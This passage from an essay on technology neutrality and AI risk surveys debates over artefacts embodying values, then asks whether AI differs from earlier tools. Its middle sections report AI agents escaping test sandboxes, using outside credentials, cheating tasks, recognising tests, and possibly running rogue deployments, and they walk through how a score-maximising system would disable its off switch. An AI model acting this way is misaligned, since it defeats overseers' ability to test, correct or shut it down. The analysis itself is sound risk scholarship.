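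The Dutch philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes had already based a theory on designers' intentions. On their account, which Costa and Andrade set out, an artefact embodies a value if it was designed for that value and its designed properties can achieve or contribute to the value in suitable circumstances. Their best example is a sea dike, whose purpose of protecting people from floods can hardly be separated from the value of safety. A knife's purpose, by contrast, is cutting, which is separate from the good or bad that people achieve by it.

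They distinguish the values designers intend from those the object embodies and those its use achieves. If engineers design a dike that cannot hold back the sea, they intend safety, but the dike does not embody it. This distinction avoids crediting an object for good intentions alone. It also answers the stadium argument, because the dike's builders may have wanted wages, promotion or fame, but the dike is not for any of these.

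Pitt could reply that the concern for safety existed only in the engineers' minds, not in the earth and stone. Miller answers that objects outlast the people who made them. Most New York subway stations have many stairs and few lifts, and adding lifts would mean digging up much of the system and moving water pipes and cables. People may now care far more about disabled passengers than the builders did, but the stairs still keep those passengers out. The builders' decision is more than a trivial trace of their preferences because later generations cannot easily undo it.

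Miller also proposes a test for whether an artefact embodies a value. It does if it has a morally significant function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if there is no other reasonable justification for those features. He discusses the furnaces of the Nazi death camps, using research by the philosopher Eric Katz. Only mass murder explains their design. They had more chambers than ordinary crematorium furnaces, to burn bodies faster, and they did not keep the ashes of different people apart, because no family was going to bury them.

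The test gives less certain results in ordinary cases. Miller says that cities put dividers on benches to stop homeless people from sleeping there. But dividers can also serve as armrests that help elderly people stand up. If that is a reasonable justification, the bench passes the test, and a designer could conceal one purpose by finding a second, reasonable one.

Miller also rejects line 1 of Pitt's argument, because values built into objects are often most effective when people don't notice them. Heyndels replies that a value can be hard to notice without being impossible to identify. A non-programmer could not tell from the code of the social network X whether it promotes its owner's posts, but a programmer might. He thinks critics should attack line 2 instead, and he seems to be right, since somebody eventually noticed the value in every case Miller offers.

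Much of the thesis survives these replies. Many artefacts may still be morally neutral. Heyndels also leaves open a weaker thesis, that artefacts embody values but these always conflict and cancel out, though he doubts that anyone could work out whether they do. He agrees with Pitt that blame belongs with people. The values in an artefact come from what people intended, or from their culpable failure to think about whom it might harm.

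### The low bridges of Long Island

The bridge Pitt discusses comes from the most famous example in this debate. Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* describes some 200 low bridges over Long Island's parkways, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner argued that Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, had them built that low to keep buses out, which would make it hard for poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, to reach the beaches.

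The German sociologist Bernward Joerges, in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), traced this story to two interviews in Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses and told Caro that Moses had ordered bridges too low for buses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who noticed the low bridges decades later, measured eleven feet at the kerb with a yardstick, and drew his own conclusion.

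Joerges gives more ordinary explanations for the low bridges. Authorities across the United States barred buses and lorries from parkways, which planners had designed as long, thin parks for pleasure driving. He knew of only one exception at the time, the road from Washington to George Washington's home at Mount Vernon. Raising the bridges on Long Island would have been expensive, and people could also get there by train or on ordinary roads. But Moses did block a railway branch line to Jones Beach, his favourite project, which Caro took as further evidence of prejudice. Joerges does not defend Moses's character, and he concedes that the story could well have been true. In *Scams Cannot Be Busted*, Joerges (1999) denied setting out to disprove Winner's account.

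Suppose Shapiro's account is accurate and the ban on buses is also part of the explanation. The bridges would then embody Moses's prejudice by van de Poel and Kroes's standard, because he had them designed to exclude people and they could do so. They might not by Miller's standard, because a ban on buses is another reasonable justification for a low bridge. The two standards can therefore lead to different conclusions even when the facts are settled. Either way, the bridges would have made the exclusion last longer, since a government can repeal a ban much more easily than it can raise 200 bridges.

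Heyndels thinks it hardly matters whether the story is true, since an invented bridge would refute Pitt just as well. That is correct if the aim is to show that a bridge *could* embody racism, but an invented example can't show how often real technologies have harmful purposes built into them.

Winner also argued that some technologies require particular political arrangements, whatever their designers want. According to Joerges, Winner held that people could not choose nuclear power and keep democratic forms of society. France has produced most of its electricity from nuclear power for decades and is still a democracy, so this claim looks false. A weaker claim, that nuclear plants make armed guards and official secrecy more likely, is more plausible. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) return to Winner's bridges and extend the analysis to the algorithms that select what people see on social media.

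### A knife, a warhead and a list of applicants

The neutrality thesis fits a kitchen knife well. Cutting is neither good nor bad, and a knife is not to blame for a stabbing. The claim about behaviour is less secure, because a quarrel in a kitchen can turn deadly more easily than the same quarrel in a corridor. Some manufacturers sell kitchen knives with rounded tips, which chop vegetables well but are much worse for stabbing. A knife like that embodies a concern for safety on van de Poel and Kroes's account, although an ordinary knife embodies no moral value.

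A nuclear warhead is harder to call neutral. In *Reductionist Philosophy of Technology*, a review of an earlier book by Pitt, Shrader-Frechette (2000) argues that a technology is not neutral if people designed it for a purpose such as indiscriminate killing and cannot use it in any way that thwarts that purpose. Costa and Andrade call weapons of mass destruction wrong in themselves because they were made only to destroy an enemy. They reject the defence that warheads keep the peace by deterring attack, arguing that a country needs this protection only because its rivals have such weapons too.

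Defenders of deterrence could answer that a warhead does its job best if nobody ever fires it. On that view, the explosion is distinct from the value the weapon serves, just as cutting is distinct from its purposes. Nuclear explosives have even had peaceful uses, as when Soviet engineers set off a nuclear device underground in 1966 to put out a burning gas well in Uzbekistan. So a warhead might count as neutral under a lenient version of the thesis, but that would not make people living near a missile base any safer.

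Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a system it tried to build for ranking job applicants. The system had learned to mark down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". As far as anyone knows, the engineers did not want this, but they had trained the system on ten years of CVs, most of them from men.

On van de Poel and Kroes's account, the system does not embody unfairness, because nobody designed it to be unfair to women. Heyndels's account covers the case better because it includes unintended functions. His example is a Hewlett-Packard camera that followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. He argues that such devices go against fairness if they add to existing inequalities, even when their makers meant well.

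In a 2023 essay, Pitt discussed a similar problem, face recognition programs that had trouble identifying black people, and said the bias lay in the programmers and the data they used. Costa and Andrade object that programmers can be free of prejudice and still produce a biased program. The Amazon case supports them, because the pattern came from a decade of CVs and could have appeared even if the engineers were entirely fair-minded.

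The ranking system also provides the clearest answer to Pitt's demand that critics show him the value. A tester can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the word "women's" and count how often the system ranks each version higher. Pitt could still say that the count is only a number and that "unfair" is the tester's judgment. But he and his critics would then agree about everything that affects the applicants and disagree only about how to describe it.

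An applicant who loses a job in this way cannot sensibly blame the software, but she can blame the company, including for harm it did not foresee but should have checked for. The claim about behaviour fails here. A recruiter with 500 applications and a ranked list will probably read the ones at the top, so the list changes whom the company interviews even if the recruiter has no prejudice.

### From neutrality to fear

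People could have good reason to fear artefacts even if Pitt is right that no artefact contains any values. An earthquake contains no values and bears no blame, yet people are right to fear it. Someone can estimate how large a danger is without asking whether its cause is good or evil.

An object could be neutral in itself and still have almost nothing but terrible uses. Miller misses this when he explains what is at stake in the debate. He imagines a country overrun by zombies, whose government considers building gas chambers to kill them. He argues that if the neutrality thesis is true, gas chambers must have good uses as well as bad ones, and engineers would have to weigh one against the other. But an engineer who agreed with Pitt about values could refuse to build an object solely because almost all its uses are terrible.

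A neutral tool can increase expected harm by helping attackers more than defenders. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into companies' computers, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs $1 million. The yearly loss is $100 million. Then a new tool goes on sale to everybody. Attackers use it to make 2,000 attempts, and defenders use it to stop a larger share of them. If the success rate falls to 6 per cent, there are 120 break-ins and the loss rises to $120 million. If it falls to 4 per cent, there are 80 and the loss drops to $80 million. The tool's values, if it has any, and its users' characters are the same in both cases. Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends on the contest between them, so we cannot infer it from the claim that AI is neutral.

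The price of a tool matters too. *On Guns and other Devices* notes that a good rifle cost about $40 in the 1860s, many months' wages for an unskilled labourer, while an AK-47 in an African war zone now costs about $30. A low price doesn't make a gun more wicked, but it lets many more people use one. The same reasoning applies to computer break-ins, which cost so little when GPT-6.2 Astra carried them out in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

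How much people should fear a tool also depends on what they stand to lose from it. In feudal Japan, the upper class trained with swords from childhood. Guns let an untrained commoner kill a samurai, and the Tokugawa government collected the guns and took control of gunmakers. The essay suggests that the rulers feared losing power. Their fear may have been well founded, but a peasant had much less reason to share it. Similarly, a technology that threatens translators' income may be welcome to people who could never afford a translator.

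A technology that embodies values is not necessarily frightening, because the values may be good. Sea dikes, speed bumps and warning signs all embody safety. Modern refrigerators run without CFCs because of a decision to protect the ozone layer. If Pitt's critics are right that AI systems embody values, the next step is to find out which values those are.

Good values do not guarantee safety, though. Engineers built the levees around New Orleans to protect the city, and people settled on low ground behind them. When levees failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, about 80 per cent of the city flooded. Good values can also conflict. Costa and Andrade want phone makers to protect their customers' privacy but leave the police a lawful way into criminals' phones, which a hacker or a repressive government might also use.

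Some optimists who describe AI as a tool also rely on values being built into it. Marc Andreessen can consistently call AI neutral in every sense, since he thinks it has no goals and that people control it. But Yann LeCun expects engineers to make future systems safe by building obedience and guardrails into them, so he cannot consistently say the same. A guardrail that stops a system from helping to make a bomb is a value its designers deliberately built in, just as the builders of a dike designed it for safety. LeCun's reassurance therefore depends on whether the guardrails will work, and calling AI a tool gives no reason to think they will.

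## Whether AI differs in kind from earlier tools

Guardrails, inspections and safety laws have made aircraft and medicines fairly safe, partly because of facts about aircraft and medicines themselves. For example, pilots decide where an aircraft goes, and a drug company can withdraw a bad batch. AI differs in kind from earlier tools if facts like these don't hold for AI, because methods that worked for aircraft may then fail. If AI only does more of what computers already did, the old methods should still work, though they may need more money and staff.

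A difference in degree can grow large enough to have the same effect as a difference in kind. A fire brigade that arrives in ten minutes can protect a town where fires take an hour to spread, but not one where they take five minutes.

Six differences come up most often. Each would remove something that people relied on to govern earlier tools.

| Proposed difference | What people could rely on with earlier tools | Position in late 2026 |
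|---|---|---|
| Agents choose their own steps | A person decides on each important action | Established, though people still interrupt agents often |
| Behaviour comes from training | Designers can specify what the tool will do | Established |
| One system serves many purposes | Regulators know what a product is for | Matter of degree |
| Copies spread cheaply | Making and moving the tool takes time and materials | Matter of degree |
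| AI speeds up AI research | People can learn from one version before a much stronger one arrives | Some speed-up is likely; a self-sustaining loop depends on future systems |
| AI replaces its users and supervisors | The tool needs people, who can refuse or stop it | Depends on future systems |

### Agents that choose their own steps

Someone who gives an AI agent a goal may never see the steps it takes to get there, whereas someone who swings a hammer decides where it lands. Thermostats and autopilots also act without a person, but engineers decided in advance on the few things they can do. An agent that writes and runs programs has a far wider range of actions.

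In *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) argue that people misunderstand this kind of independence. Human autonomy is the capacity to choose, and it makes people morally responsible. A computer's autonomy may mean only that the machine takes in data its programmer did not supply, so the programmer cannot know the exact results in advance. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in this sense. When people hear a machine called autonomous, they imagine something with free will and interests of its own, and become afraid.

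Johnson and Verdicchio's main example is a thought experiment by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, in which a chess-playing robot kills a person who tries to unplug it. They ask who put the knife in the robot's hand. To stab anyone, the robot would need a gripping arm, sensors that could find the victim, and software to guide the blade. People would have had to build all of these or give the robot the means to acquire them.

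The distinction between unpredictability and free will is sound, but a system can cause harm without free will, so a programmer who cannot predict what it will do has a reason to be careful with it. The question about the knife is also easier to answer now than in 2017, because the computer and network access an agent needs for ordinary office work is also enough to break into another computer.

Johnson and Verdicchio also accuse writers who worry about AI of "sociotechnical blindness", meaning that they forget the people and institutions every AI system depends on. A trading program does nothing until a stock exchange connects it, and a stock exchange has no purpose without people who want to make money. That is true, but people can be part of a system and still be too slow to control it. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million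 in roughly 45 minutes before staff could stop it.

The paper concedes at the end that "inadequately bounded AI" can escape human control, and that switching it off will become more disruptive as people come to depend on it. It argues that people should direct their anxiety at those who design, fund and test the systems. This is close to LeCun's view that OpenAI's leaky sandboxes were to blame for the Hugging Face breach. This argument changes whom the public should hold responsible, but it does not reduce the danger.

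The strongest evidence on autonomy comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models. In early 2026 it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. This finding falls well short of a takeover, because starting a rogue deployment is easier than keeping it hidden from engineers who are looking for it. Still, nobody has had to consider this risk with earlier tools such as lathes.

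In daily use, people still supervise agents fairly closely. Anthropic's figures for its programming agent, which Ftrain quotes, show that 99.9% of uninterrupted runs lasted less than about 42 minutes. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, the model of the time, could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a program may finish five hours of human work in a few minutes, and both are several model generations old. Anthropic's figures do show that agents paused for advice and that users interrupted them.

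### Behaviour that comes from training

Engineers who design a bridge can calculate what load it will bear. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI developers grow their systems and do not craft them in this way. Developers understand the procedure that adjusts billions of numbers inside a model, but they do not know what most of those numbers do. The book compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners that contain no energy. The argument for fear then goes as follows:

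1. Training rewards a system for how it behaves.
2. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour during training.
3. Those goals can lead to different behaviour in new circumstances.
4. So good behaviour in training is weak evidence of how a much more powerful system will behave.

People have long relied on things they didn't fully understand. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it steadied their patients' moods, and farmers trust dogs whose behaviour nobody specified. Observation was enough in both cases. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to explain why it would fail with AI. They argue that a mistake with superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it.

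Tests of current models support both sides. Anthropic puts its models in a deliberately weakened test environment and counts how often they use files or credentials from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the latest results, in which Claude Mythos 5 did this in about 40% of scenarios and the newer Mythos 5.2 in about 3%. This more than tenfold drop in one generation fits LeCun's view that engineers can make AI safe by trial and error.

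However, compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Lithium, by contrast, cannot detect a clinical trial and change its effects. The nearest precedent is the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Researchers discovered this by measuring exhaust on the open road. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software deliberately, so investigators could find the instructions and the people responsible, but there may be no such instructions to find when a model learns to recognise tests.

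This difference is therefore real, and it already affects how much anyone can conclude from a safety test. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) similarly objects to comparing AI with electricity or the internet, calling AI "far more unknowable".

### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

LeCun's contrast between chimpanzees and orangutans rests on the idea that the wish to dominate evolved in animals that live in groups and compete for rank. AI systems have no such ancestry. On this view, even a very intelligent system would lack the wish to dominate people, just as a calculator does, unless engineers built that wish in.

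He is probably right that intelligence alone does not produce ambition. The standard reply is that a system can have a reason to resist control without any ambition. In a public exchange with LeCun in 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if somebody has switched it off. Hinton similarly argues that power helps with almost any goal.

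Suppose a system scores 1 for finishing its task and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch, so a system that only maximises its score will disable it. If its designers subtract 0.2 for touching the switch, the expected score for disabling it falls to 0.8, and the system leaves it alone.

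LeCun replied to Russell that nobody would be foolish enough to build a powerful machine without safeguards like that penalty. His answer works if engineers can write the penalty down and be sure the system follows it. They cannot do so with a language model, whose aims come from training, so LeCun puts his hopes in a different design with explicit objectives. Yudkowsky has long argued that even an explicit penalty would have gaps, since a clever system might leave the switch alone but persuade its operator never to use it.

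So far, the behaviour Bengio describes looks more like that of Russell's robot than that of a chimpanzee. He says agents have broken out of containment to cheat on their tasks, which suggests they were pursuing a score rather than power. That fits LeCun's claim about ambition, but agents that break into a computer can harm its owner even if they aren't seeking power.

### Many purposes and many copies

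Governments mostly regulate products by purpose. A drug company tests a medicine against the disease it is supposed to treat, and an inspector knows what a lift is for. GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, can also write a research report or help build its own successor. A safety test for one of these uses provides little evidence about the others.

Computers and electricity were general-purpose too, and governments regulated what people did with them. Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of numerical forecasts of extinction, want to treat AI the same way. The summary in their *At a glance* compares trying to build a model nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer nobody can use for bad things. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a capable model can supply skill that its user lacks, such as teaching a would-be burglar to pick locks, and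 an ordinary computer does not. AI is more general than a computer, and the difference is one of degree.

Software was also easy to copy before AI. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a small program that copied itself from machine to machine. It reached perhaps 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time, and Morris could not recall it. Similarly, nobody can recall every copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) once a developer publishes them.

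AI does change what people can copy. Hinton told the BBC in 2023 that it was as if whenever one of 10,000 people learned something, they all knew it. Copies can also share a weakness. Suppose a trick fools one clerk in a hundred, and a bank has 1,000 clerks who think independently. A fraudster can expect to fool about ten, and will almost never fool them all. If the bank replaces the clerks with 1,000 copies of one model that has a 1 per cent chance of falling for the trick, the expected number is still ten, but the trick will probably fool either all of the copies or none. A fleet of driverless cars running the same model could likewise all mishandle a roadblock.

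The main thing that slows copying is the computing power needed to run the copies. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times the computing power available to ordinary users. A thief who stole a leading model would not get the data centre that runs it. Chips and power stations are large, expensive and easy to find, so governments have a means of controlling the strongest systems that they never had with the Morris program.

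### AI that speeds up AI research

The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design an even better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion", as Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. This process, now called recursive self-improvement, would leave engineers without the time they had with the jet engine to study one crash before building the next model.

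Good's conclusion does not follow unless the gains from each round are large enough. Suppose one unit of improvement helps researchers find another half unit, which helps them find a quarter, and so on. The total never passes two units. If each round gives more than the one before, the total has no ceiling. Ramez Naam, a futurist who is usually optimistic about new technology, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that this feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

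METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, is the best evidence so far of how quickly AI is speeding up its own development. It draws on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times the old pace without that help.

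The estimate has several weak points:

- It varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace with the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes.
- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. METR says much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.
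- Some sceptics attribute the progress to Anthropic's fast-growing spending on computing, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. METR was confident that growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it, but that leaves other kinds of spending.

Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish defended the deletions by saying that publishing the causes would help other companies go faster. That may be true, but without the causes, the public has to take the most important part of the argument on trust.

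Hyperdimensional, a newsletter by an employee of OpenAI, distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology is an important input into making more of it, from strong recursion. Weak recursion is not new, since toolmakers have long used machine tools to make better machine tools. The newsletter treats handing AI control over its successors as a separate and much worse step. By Anthropic's count, Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company adopted by May. But METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" that this could change soon.

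Other evidence supports this. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In a review of Anthropic's August risk report (2026), METR agreed that the company's models as of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

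A doubling of pace is a difference in degree, but it already makes regulation harder. In the two years a government might take to write a safety rule, the technology now advances as far as it once did in four.

### Whether AI can replace the people who supervise it

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the report was false. Earlier technologies needed people like Petrov to run them, and any of those people could hesitate, refuse or call the police. An AI system that could do all of their jobs would remove this check.

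No current system can do all of them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new tests for AI. Its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such models would therefore be poor replacements for the people who test AI.

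The length of task that AI can complete depends heavily on whether researchers measure it in tests or in real work. METR's best-known chart ranks test tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and in early 2026 Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80 per cent of the time at tasks of about four hours. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used records of real work inside two AI companies and found that models reached the same success rate only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Test designers choose tasks that are tidier than real work and have clear answers.

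An 80 per cent success rate also leaves plenty for people to do. If a job has ten steps, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of success, and all of them must go right, the whole job succeeds about 11 per cent of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). An agent that detects its mistakes and tries again would do better.

These results may understate AI's effect. METR (2026) warned in February that its study of programmers probably gave a lower bound on how much AI helps them, because it was missing the tasks where the programmers expected AI to help most. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

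Supervision can also fail before AI replaces anyone. A manager who approves 500 pages of AI-written code in an afternoon has done little supervising. Companies can reach this point gradually, without deciding to hand over control, and even when no model is as good as their staff.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor gave the fullest case against a difference in kind in April 2025, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they do not mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They mean that AI is a tool that people can and should control, and that controlling it requires neither drastic laws nor a technical breakthrough. Their reasoning can be set out in four steps:

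1. A new ability affects society only when people put it to use.
2. Organisations are slow to use AI where mistakes are costly, because of law, habit and the need to reorganise their work.
3. In the meantime, people can decide what AI has access to and what it may do.
4. So rapid progress in the laboratory does not by itself take control away from people.

Electricity fits this pattern. American cities had power stations in the 1880s, but most factories did not reorganise around electric motors until the 1920s. According to Velikov's summary, *AI as Normal Technology* argues that use in safety-critical areas lags decades behind what the technology can do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that the argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside it. For example, a system might need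 a hospital's permission to operate, which it could not get by rewriting its own code.

The weakest step in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is the claim that risks arise only with use. The agents that breached Hugging Face got out of OpenAI's own sandboxes, so caution at hospitals and banks would not have prevented the breach. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that running agents inside a company is already use. But then slow adoption elsewhere would not protect against accidents at the companies that have the strongest models and adopt them fastest.

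Slow adoption can make some dangers worse. Criminals can use a new hacking tool without a compliance review, while the bank they attack may need months to approve and install a better defence.

In a September 2026 note, Narayanan predicts that even complete automation of individual tasks would not cause a sudden break, because people would still do the work that nobody can specify between those tasks. He observes that many software teams still need programmers even though AI now writes nearly all of their code. He thinks this continued need for people is good for safety. But he accepts that the argument could stop working in a fully closed loop, where AI develops its successors without people, and he considers such a loop a better target for regulation than superintelligence.

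His view is closer to Bengio's than the word "normal" suggests. Both think people can keep control of AI and want rules to protect that control. They disagree about how soon the danger might arrive and how much governments must do beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the premise Bengio and he share, because they think no rule short of a ban on superintelligence would be enough.

### Which forecasts have held up

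Some forecasts have overestimated AI, and others have underestimated it. In 2016, Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Programs did become very good at reading scans, but hospitals still employ and train radiologists. In January 2022, LeCun said that no model trained on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, ChatGPT could answer questions about situations like this.

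LeCun also expected engineers to build machines about as clever as a cat before more intelligent ones. Progress has come in many steps, as he predicted, but not in the order he expected. AI has already settled problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, even though no robot yet moves around a cluttered house as well as a cat.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2021 what the world would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say he was mostly wrong about its social effects, which he has conceded. He later led the team behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which self-improving AI soon overtakes people. Mowshowitz reads METR's estimate as putting Anthropic several months ahead of that scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario overstates the length of real tasks AI can complete by a factor of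 more than 100. Both can be right, because Mowshowitz is looking at the pace of progress on tests, while Naam is measuring reliability at work.

METR's finding also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

In these cases, people who expected AI's abilities to grow quickly were usually right, as were those who expected society to change slowly. This record supports the fear of hacking, which depends mostly on AI's abilities, but is evidence against the fear of sudden mass unemployment, which depends on how quickly employers change. It provides the least evidence about the most extreme claims, because nobody has yet built the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares expect to be fatal, or the controllable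 design that LeCun expects to be safe.

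## What technological optimism claims

Technological optimists such as Yann LeCun, Marc Andreessen and Dario Amodei disagree about how good the future will be, how sure anyone can be of it, and what people must do to bring it about. LeCun is confident in an AI design that nobody has built yet, Andreessen has faith in markets, and Amodei calls himself an optimist but also warns of catastrophe.

### Danaher's definition

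In *Techno-Optimism* (2022), the philosopher John Danaher defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in making the good prevail over the bad. He means technology as a whole, so liking mobile phones isn't enough to make someone a techno-optimist. The view can be about the present, the future or both, and it comes in stronger and weaker forms.

| Form | How far the good prevails | How certain this is | Technology's role |
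|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | By a long way | Certain | Necessary and sufficient |
| Moderate | By a moderate distance | More likely than not | Important |
| Weak | Narrowly | Possible | Important but not decisive |

People can combine these commitments differently, for example by thinking that a wonderful future is possible but unlikely. They can also be optimistic about AI's effects on one group and pessimistic about its effects on another, so a translator might expect AI to be good for humanity but bad for translators.

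Optimism in this sense is compatible with fear. Danaher describes conservative optimists, who think that the good prevails now but could easily stop prevailing, and that people must work hard to protect it.

### A good world or a better one

Peter Königs, another philosopher, objects that Danaher's definition is too strict. Someone who firmly believes that technology will make the world much better is surely a techno-optimist, even if she has never considered whether the world contains more good than bad. Königs adds that people argue about techno-optimism to decide whether to speed technology up or hold it back, and for that they only need to know whether it will make things better or worse.

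Danaher had already considered a simpler version of this idea. Suppose the world is miserable and will stay that way, except that everyone will get an extra ice cream each week. That future is slightly better than the present, but nobody would call it a reason for optimism. A definition of optimism could require a substantial improvement instead, but it would then need a threshold for "substantial". Danaher thinks the least arbitrary answer is "enough to make the good prevail".

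The ice cream example shows that a world can get better and still be bad. It doesn't undermine Königs's practical point, since the people in that miserable world should still accept the ice cream.

Königs's own definition also takes account of risk. He defines an optimist about a technology as someone who thinks it is better to have it than to go without, given its possible outcomes and how likely each one is. He imagines a technology with an 80 per cent chance of doing good and a 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction. Anyone who claimed to be optimistic about it would seem to be making a cynical joke. *The technology bucket error* makes the same point about a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe.

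The two definitions can classify the same person differently. If Amodei puts the chance of extinction at 25 per cent, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports, and expects a very good world otherwise, he is an optimist by Danaher's definition, because he thinks the good will probably prevail. By Königs's definition, those odds would make him a pessimist. When the head of an AI company says he is optimistic, he may therefore mean only that he thinks disaster is less likely than success.

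### The argument applied to the past and to AI

Danaher sets out the argument that any techno-optimist has to make:

1. **Facts:** the present or future world probably has certain features.
2. **Values:** people should judge those features by certain values, such as health or freedom.
3. **Evaluation:** by those values, the good probably prevails over the bad.
4. **Technology:** technology probably plays a key role in this.
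5. So techno-optimism is the correct view.

Danaher's main example of optimism about the present is the psychologist Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Pinker cites long-run improvements in life expectancy, poverty, education and much else. In 1800, for instance, more than four in ten children died before the age of five, compared with about one in 25 today. He also appeals to an equally wide range of values, a strategy Danaher calls "pluralistic overwhelm" because a critic who rejects one value will probably accept another. To support the technology premise, Pinker can point to better crops and medicines, although he sees reason, science and humanism as the deeper causes of progress.

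The evaluation premise is harder to establish. A fall in child deaths shows that the world has improved, but not that the good now outweighs the bad, so Pinker's evidence supports optimism in Königs's sense more directly than in Danaher's. Whether the good outweighs the bad also depends on whose good counts. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Vitalik Buterin, himself an optimist, calls meat production the largest moral catastrophe that humans can justly be blamed for today in *My techno-optimism* (2023).

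*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) provides material for the same argument about the future. Its factual claims start with the arrival of "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running in millions of copies. Amodei suggests it could bring about a century of scientific and social progress in five to ten years. The values in the essay include health, relief from poverty, peace and meaningful work.

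Amodei supports this forecast mainly with examples from biology, a field he has worked in. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that talent is scarce. Some discoveries also come much later than they could have. Scientists had known about the bacterial mechanism behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that a much larger number of talented researchers, human or artificial, could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

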